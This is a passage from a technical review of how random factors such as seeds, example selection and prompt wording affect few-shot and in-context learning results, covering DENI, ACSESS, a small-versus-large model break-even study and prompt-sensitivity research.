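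DENI makes all its versions from one model, so if that model has already collapsed, the versions may collapse too. The results with LoRA on MRPC are somewhat reassuring. The deviation without mitigation was 6.4 points, large enough to suggest that some runs failed, and DENI reduced it to 0.6. But this is a weak test because the team used small models that rarely failed.

To address such failures, Bui and Wang multiply the corrections from correctly classified examples by a factor that grows steadily from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. Early in training, this prevents those corrections from cancelling out the ones from misclassified examples. The method adds almost no training time.

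For RoBERTa-large, the method raised average accuracy from 78.7% to 85.8% and cut the average deviation from 11.1 to 1.4 points. The nine-model ensemble was slightly less accurate but steadier. For Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta whose runs seldom failed, accuracy rose by only 2.3 points and the deviation fell only from 2.4 to 2.2. The method seems mainly to protect against failed runs, and to be much less useful for reducing variation between successful ones.

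Bui and Wang also prove that training will not stall under certain conditions. One is that the corrections from wrongly classified examples stay at least τ times as large as those from correct ones, where τ is the highest value the factor can take. They call this condition mild because τ can be tiny, but their main experiments set τ to 1, which makes it much stricter. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for the method than the proof is.

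### Choosing better examples with ACSESS

For in-context learning, the obvious factor to control is sample choice, which Pecher and colleagues had named as the most important one. Pecher, Srba and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Combination of Sample Selection Strategies for Few-Shot Learning*, a paper they revised in April 2026, propose a method called ACSESS. It does not rely on a single idea of what makes a good example, and gives each candidate *x* a weighted score:

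score(*x*) = *w*₁*c*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*c*₂(*x*) + …

Each *c* is one criterion's rating of the example, from 0 to 1, and each *w* is that criterion's weight. The method selects the examples with the highest scores. The criteria include how hard an example is to learn, how often a model forgets it during training, and how close it lies to the boundary between two classes.

ACSESS uses three procedures to decide which criteria to keep.

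- Forward selection starts with none and keeps adding the criterion that improves accuracy most, until nothing helps.
- Backward selection starts with all of them and removes criteria for as long as accuracy improves.
- A regression tests 150 random combinations and estimates how much each criterion contributes. It sets the weights of unhelpful criteria to zero.

The final combination keeps only the criteria that all three procedures select, with weights that are either equal or taken from the regression. For in-context learning, it favoured examples that were hard to learn, rarely forgotten and close to a class boundary, and that the model was uncertain about. It included no criteria that favour typical examples.

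The team compared 23 selection strategies on five language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Zephyr, LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen families. They also tested three approaches that use gradients to update the model's parameters: Prototypical Networks, MAML and few-shot fine-tuning. They used six text datasets and, for the gradient-based approaches, eight image datasets. Each task had five classes with five examples per class.

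Pecher and colleagues report that their combined method had average gains over random examples of up to 2.5 points for in-context learning and 1.8 points for the gradient-based approaches. Its average gain across the five language models was 2.4 points, about 0.9 points more than the 1.5 from the much simpler rule of choosing the hardest examples.

ACSESS led the best specialised rival, CASE, by only 0.16 points, and the two used almost the same amount of GPU time. With equal weights, ACSESS was faster but fell about 0.17 points behind CASE. *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning* (2025), which introduced CASE, found that older selection methods such as Graph Cut did no better than random choice. The ACSESS experiments do not clearly contradict this, because Graph Cut was only about 0.2 points better than a fixed random set there, and the older criteria became competitive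 mainly in combination.

These are gains in average accuracy, not reductions in variation. When the team repeated the selection with new seeds, the results of ACSESS had a standard deviation of up to 0.5 points, compared with 0 to 0.1 for most methods that look for a representative subset. Some of those methods show no variation because they always choose the same examples, even if the examples are poor. ACSESS varied less than most of the criteria it combines, but the evidence that it improves accuracy is stronger than the evidence that it reduces variation.

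ACSESS also needs far more labels than the five examples per class it selects. It chose them from up to 200 labelled examples per class and needed a separate validation set to compare the criteria. Performance was similar with 50 labelled examples per class. With 10, the benefit fell by about 20 to 40%, and with fewer it soon disappeared.

### When random choice is good enough

In *Use Random Selection for Now*, the same group (Cegin, Pecher and colleagues, 2024) reached a much less favourable conclusion about selection for text augmentation, where a language model writes extra training texts for a smaller classifier. They started with 20 labelled examples per class and asked Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B or Mistral-7B to write five new texts for each, either as paraphrases or from scratch. The prompts included examples chosen by one of eight selection strategies, random examples, or no examples.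 The team then trained RoBERTa on the original and new texts together.

Seven datasets, three language models and three sets of starting examples gave 63 cases. On test data from the same source as the training data, random examples produced the best classifier in 20 cases. The most successful informed strategy, which picks the most similar examples, was best in 16, and was significantly better than the best baseline in only 9 of these. If all ten options were equally good, each would be best in about six cases, so random selection did well. But Cegin and colleagues overstate the result when they write that random selection was best in the majority of cases, because 20 of 63 is about a third.

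On data from a different source, random selection won only 6 cases and prompts without examples won 10. The best strategy, which showed the language model the most mutually different of its own earlier texts, won 14. Its lead over the best baseline was significant in 6 of those 14 cases. On average, each informed strategy either improved results slightly or made them worse.

Both results can be true, for several reasons. In augmentation, the chosen examples influence the classifier only indirectly, through the new texts, and the classifier also trains on all the original examples. The pool was a tenth the size of the largest one available to ACSESS, so selection had less room to help. Cegin and colleagues also tested some of the criteria that ACSESS uses, but only one at a time. A hard example may also clarify a class boundary in a prompt but be a poor model for new training texts. No experiment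 has tested these explanations separately, so it is unclear whether ACSESS itself would help with augmentation.

The benefit of ACSESS also depends on the number of examples per class. With one example per class, it beat random selection by up to 4 points for in-context learning and up to 7 for the gradient-based approaches. At 30 to 40 per class, the benefit had largely disappeared. This is less clear for the language models, because ACSESS and random selection converged only after accuracy had begun to drop. With five classes, 40 examples per class makes 200 in total, and the team suspects that the prompts had become too long for the models.

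Independent studies also find that the advantage shrinks but does not always vanish. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) tested Mistral on detecting illicit promotion and found that choosing similar examples beat random choice at almost every prompt size. In two-class tasks, the gap narrowed once prompts contained about 32 examples, but it remained substantial in tasks with more classes. In the ACSESS experiments, by contrast, choosing similar examples was on average slightly worse than random choice, so the value of similarity appears to depend on the task.

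Researchers often reuse one random set of examples in long prompts to reduce computing costs, since the computer can process that part of the prompt once and store the result (*Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, 2025). *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) tested adding a few examples similar to the new question to a large fixed set, using Google's Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash. With a random fixed set, this method did better than random selection alone. Where choosing every example by similarity worked best, the paper's two strategies matched its accuracy at about half the computing cost with 50 examples and a tenth with 200.

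## What the variation means for comparing language models

A developer with a few hundred labelled texts can train a small model on them or put some of them in a large model's prompt. In *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) asked how many labels the small model needs to outperform the large one, and how much randomness changes that number. The January 2026 version of the paper puts the average at 100 labels.

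### How the break-even study works

The team compared eight language models on eight English datasets. Seven of the datasets also appeared in their study of individual randomness factors, and the eighth, BoolQ, contains yes/no questions about a passage. They tested four approaches.

- Fine-tuning, with the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa.
- Prompting, which gives a general model instructions but no examples. The models were Flan-T5, LLaMA-2 13B, LLaMA-3 8B, Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and GPT-4o mini, a small commercial OpenAI model from July 2024.
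- In-context learning, with the same six models.
- Instruction-tuning, which trains a general model further on labelled examples written as prompts with answers. The team did this with Flan-T5, Mistral and Zephyr.

The researchers began with one label per class and added more in increasingly large steps, up to the full dataset if necessary. They repeated fine-tuning 100 times, the GPT-4o mini experiments 10 times and everything else 20 times. Each run used a different random seed, so the data, the starting values and the examples in the prompt all varied at once.

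The study defines two break-even points. The first is where the small model's average F1 score overtakes the large model's. The second is where the small model's average minus one standard deviation exceeds the large model's average plus one standard deviation. Suppose a large model using in-context learning averages 80 with a standard deviation of 2, and a fine-tuned small model has a standard deviation of 1. The small model reaches the first point when its average passes 80 and the second when it passes 83.

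These are the numbers of labels that the best fine-tuned model needed to reach the first and second points against the best model from each of the other approaches:

| Dataset (classes) | Prompting | In-context learning | Instruction-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (2) | 350, 900 | 9,000, 20,000 | 20,000, never |
| MRPC (2) | 350, 500 | 375, 700 | 750, 1,750 |
| CoLA (2) | 350, 700 | 500, never | 1,800, never |
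| BoolQ (2) | 4,250, 6,000 | 5,000, never | 5,000, 7,500 |
| AG News (4) | 40, 60 | 300, 800 | 2,500, never |
| TREC (6) | 30, 50 | 250, 600 | 200, 900 |
| SNIPS (7) | 30, 40 | 50, never | 40, never |
| DB-Pedia (14) | 40, 40 | 50, 100 | 100, 500 |

On AG News, fine-tuning overtook in-context learning at 300 labels but needed 800, an increase of 167%, to reach the second point, where the gap exceeds the two deviations combined. On SNIPS, it was ahead on average from 50 labels but never reached the second point, even with all 15,000. This is probably because LLaMA-3 did about as well as the fine-tuned models on SNIPS and also improved with more examples, which kept the gap small.

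Pecher and colleagues report that taking variance into account raises the number of labels needed by 100 to 200% on average. The increases in the table average 126% across the 17 comparisons that have a second point. This average understates the effect because it leaves out the other 7 comparisons, in which no amount of labelled data was enough.

### Why the headline says 100 labels

The headline figure appears to come from pooled results for all models and datasets, including weak general models that are easy to beat. With in-context learning, for example, Flan-T5 put every DB-Pedia item in the same class. Pooling also lets fine-tuning's large leads on some datasets offset its deficits on others.

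The table includes only the best model for each approach. Its first break-even points average 680 labels against prompting, about 1,900 against in-context learning and 3,800 against instruction-tuning. SST2 and BoolQ dominate these averages, but even the medians are about 195, 340 and 1,275 labels, respectively.

On the four datasets with more than two classes, fine-tuning first overtook prompting and in-context learning at an average of 99 labels, so a hundred is a fair estimate for those datasets. That is too low for two-class tasks, where fine-tuning needed between 375 and 9,000 labels to overtake the best in-context learning.

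The study's results for instruction-tuning may be more useful to someone with very few labels. With only 10 labels, the instruction-tuned models came close to their performance with the full dataset. However, instruction-tuning and testing Mistral or Zephyr took about ten times as much computation as training and testing BERT.

### How much the second point guarantees

Pecher and colleagues describe the second point as a worst case, after which the small model is unlikely to score lower than the other model even if researchers use few runs. This is a rule of thumb. If both models' scores follow bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, their averages are 2σ apart at the second point. The difference between one run of each has an average of 2σ and a standard deviation of √2σ, so the small model scores lower about 8% of the time. If one model's scores hardly vary, the figure rises to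 16%. Averaging three runs of each model reduces the 8% to below 1%.

These figures assume that the two models' scores vary independently. If both models use the same data split, an easy test set may raise both scores, and a single run will then rank them more reliably.

A model can also be better on average without reaching the second point. With 100 runs of one model and 20 of another, a difference of about half a standard deviation between their averages is statistically significant. Fine-tuning may therefore be better on average on SNIPS, even though a single run could easily suggest otherwise.

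### How fair the comparison was

The team gave all the general models the same prompt, which they had developed on Mistral-7B. Prompts written for each of the other models could have raised those models' scores, and fine-tuning would then need more labels to match them.

Two other features of the study favour the general models. First, some of them had probably seen some of the datasets during training. This may explain why the smallest general model, Flan-T5, was oddly the hardest to beat on AG News. Fine-tuning needed 300 labels to overtake it, but only 100 to overtake Mistral and Zephyr and 50 to overtake the larger models. Second, the table uses the best of six general models, with the number of examples that worked best, but the better of only two fine-tuned models. This favours the general models because choosing the best result afterwards helps the group with more candidates.

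### Whether small tuned models still compete

The general models in the break-even study are now old, but small tuned models have also proved useful in newer comparisons. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared BERT and two close relatives with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard datasets. The small models were competitive and often better, at between a tenth and a hundredth of the cost. However, they had trained on 25,000 to 560,000 labelled texts, so the result is weak evidence about learning from a few hundred.

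*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) used far fewer labels. On a dataset about political grandstanding, the small model DeBERTa needed only 500 labelled pairs of texts to beat the best prompting approach, although it needed more pairs to get errors as small. In *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (2026), small fine-tuned models outperformed prompted frontier models at marking 34 grammar concepts. In a pilot, GPT-5.4 needed a prompt of 3,810 tokens (words or pieces of words) to explain the concepts, whereas a model with 0.8 billion parameters could learn them from examples.

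The broadest recent test is *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026), by Šuppa and KInIT's Jaroslav Kopčan. They studied typed decision models, a new kind of service that returns a probability for every possible answer and needs no training on the task. They replaced the models used in 24 recent language-processing papers with one of these services, TypeSafe's Jev.

Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets, counting anything within half a point as a match. Where that method was trained on the dataset's own labels, Jev matched or beat it on only 4 of 38. The most common cause of its failures was a labelling convention that isn't clear from the label's name. In one dataset, "Incitement to Violence" also covered posts promoting hate groups.

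A few hundred labels can teach a model such conventions. Šuppa and Kopčan tested this in 13 comparisons, with 500 training labels and a separate validation set. Fine-tuned small models such as RoBERTa closed a median of 59% of the gap between Jev and the published method. Adjusting Jev's probabilities and rewriting its questions closed 72%, and tuning Qwen3.8-27B, a much larger open model, closed 97%. Small tuned models still tend to beat an untuned current model on these tasks, but tuning a large model is now a better use of 500 labels for anyone able to do it.

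### How much of the variation comes from vague prompts

Prompt wording can change which model looks better, so it matters whether the sensitivity comes from the model or the prompt. Pecher examined this in the February 2026 follow-up on minimal prompts, written with Michal Spiegel, Robert Belanec and Jan Cegin. All four list KInIT as an affiliation.

Pecher and colleagues compared ten minimal prompts with ten instruction prompts on each of three datasets: SST2, AG News and MMLU (a collection of multiple-choice exam questions). Unlike the instruction prompts, the minimal prompts did not state the task or the allowed answers. One example is a review followed by "All in all, the film was". The team tested three LLaMA models, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions.

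The researchers scored answers in two ways. The first picks the label word that the model rates most probable as its next word. The second lets the model write up to 50 tokens and searches the text for a label. An answer with no label, or with more than one, counts as wrong.

For the base version of LLaMA-3.1-8B on SST2, instruction prompts raised average accuracy, as measured by the first method, from 69.2% to 85.4% and cut the standard deviation across prompts from 7.3 to 4.3 points. On MMLU, the standard deviation fell from 14.4 to 0.6 points. But on AG News the base models did better with minimal prompts, so clearer instructions do not always help.

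The second method gave an accuracy of only 4.1% on SST2 with minimal prompts, because the model often continued the review without using either label. Instruction prompts raised it to 72.7%. Such low scores are partly due to searching for exact words, which would miss an answer like "wonderful". *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and found that rigid matching often exaggerates prompt sensitivity. When another language model judged the meaning of the answers, much of the sensitivity disappeared.

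Minimal prompts also cause problems for the first method. The label words often had probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001, so the method was choosing between words the model was very unlikely to write.

### Calibration and in-context examples

The team also tested two remedies. Calibration measures which label the model favours when the input is empty and corrects for that bias. In-context learning adds two labelled examples per class. These are the standard deviations across the ten minimal prompts for LLaMA-3.1-8B, scored by probability:

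| Version and dataset | No remedy | Calibration | In-context examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-trained, SST2 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Instruction-trained, MMLU | 20.7 | 19.9 | 2.4 |
| Base, SST2 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 20.0 |

In-context examples worked far better than calibration for the instruction-trained version of LLaMA-3.2-3B. But they made the base version much less stable on SST2 and lowered its accuracy there from 82.6% to 56.6%. Pecher and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that in-context examples gave the largest improvement across all models and datasets.

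The SST2 and AG News results with instruction prompts look suspicious because adding examples barely changed them. The accuracy of base LLaMA-3.2 on SST2 went from 77.59% to 77.58%, and the average label probabilities hardly moved for any of the six models. Four worked examples would normally have some effect, so they may not have reached the models in these runs. The evidence for combining instruction prompts with examples therefore comes mainly from MMLU.

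### What happens inside the models

The team also trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict the correct label from each layer's activity. Probes on the middle layers did well with both kinds of prompt. Pecher and colleagues conclude that vague prompts cause problems mainly in the final layers. A probe can show that a layer contains the information needed for the answer, but not that the model uses it.

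In August 2026, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, reached a less reassuring conclusion. They masked different words in a question and measured how each combination of words affected the model's score *v* for the correct answer. For two words, the combined effect is

*v*(both) − *v*(first only) − *v*(second only) + *v*(neither).

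They call these effects interactions, which are different from the interactions between randomness factors. They then changed small details of the prompt, such as capital letters and separators, and checked whether the effects stayed the same. Even when the model's answer did not change, most of the important effects changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half.

The two findings are compatible because the probes examine the middle layers, while Qin and colleagues calculate their effects from the model's final output, where Pecher and colleagues locate the problem. Masked sentences are also unlike normal text, so some of the instability may not matter in ordinary use.

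Qin and colleagues tested 50 open models and found that instruction-trained models were less sensitive to prompt formatting. Including examples in the prompt also reduced sensitivity, and the first example usually made the biggest difference. Larger models were more stable than smaller ones in the same family. The break-even study found no such pattern with size among general models, but it compared models from different families and varied the data instead of the formatting.

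### The survey's advice

The survey by Pecher and colleagues collects recommendations for comparing models fairly:

- Vary as many randomness factors as the budget allows. If repeated training is too expensive, bootstrapping, which resamples the existing results, can help estimate the spread from fewer runs.
- Report the distribution of scores or at least the mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and confidence interval. For language models, also report how small changes affect the ranking.
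- Use significance tests on the results of many runs instead of comparing two averages.
- Try several prompts, because the best format for one model may be poor for another.
- Design benchmarks that lower the scores of brittle models. LMentry, a 2022 benchmark of tasks that primary school pupils could do, already does this.

Most of the survey's advice is sensible, but it also allows researchers to report only the best result across prompts, which can favour less stable models. If two models both average 80 points, with standard deviations of 1 and 3, their best scores over ten prompts will be about 81.5 and 84.6, so the less stable model would appear about three points better.

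The break-even study follows much of the advice, since it varies many factors and reports both averages and deviations. But it uses a single prompt and relies on a rule of thumb instead of a significance test.

### What users of an API cannot control

Many large models are available only through an API, a connection to the provider's servers. Users can vary the prompt, the examples and the test data, but they cannot retrain the model with different starting values or control the provider's hardware and software. Valdes Gonzalez adds that the provider may update the model, so an experiment may give different results later. The owner of a fine-tuned model can store its parameters and go back to an earlier version.

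An API may also hide or alter the model's probabilities. Jev rounds them to two decimal places, which caused one method to fail completely in the experiments by Šuppa and Kopčan. The method uses the probabilities to narrow down what a user might want, and it works only if the correct answer has a probability of zero in at most 1% of cases. On one dataset, rounding produced such zeros in 1.8% of cases, so the method listed every possible answer for every request, even though Jev's first choice was right 92.6% of the time.

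### Whether recent work follows the advice

Studies of prompt sensitivity now routinely use several prompts. Qin and colleagues used 5, the February paper used 10 of each kind, and *Flaw or Artifact?* used 12. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) treats prompt design as part of the evaluation and cites an earlier call to report the variation across plausible formats.

Ordinary comparisons of models are less careful. Valdes Gonzalez used the same prompt examples in every run, so the results cannot show how much GPT-4o or Claude depended on that choice. Šuppa and Kopčan found that the papers they re-examined, all from leading conferences between 2024 and 2026, reported scores without confidence intervals.

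Their own analysis shows why intervals matter. Jev matched or beat the published scores on 12 test sets, but it was significantly better on only 8 once they allowed for chance in the selection of test items. It was significantly worse on 30, and the results on the remaining 8 were inconclusive.

Reordering examples and making small changes during training can both alter individual answers in ways that even a full distribution of accuracy scores misses. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) made a tiny change to a small language model partway through training, then continued training the original and the altered copy on the same data. The two models gave different answers to 28 of 200 questions about everyday physical situations, yet both scored exactly 56%. Guessing would score 50%, so the models probably rated the two options nearly equally on many questions.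 In a model about 20 times larger, similar changes altered only about 0.2 to 1.5% of answers across three benchmarks.
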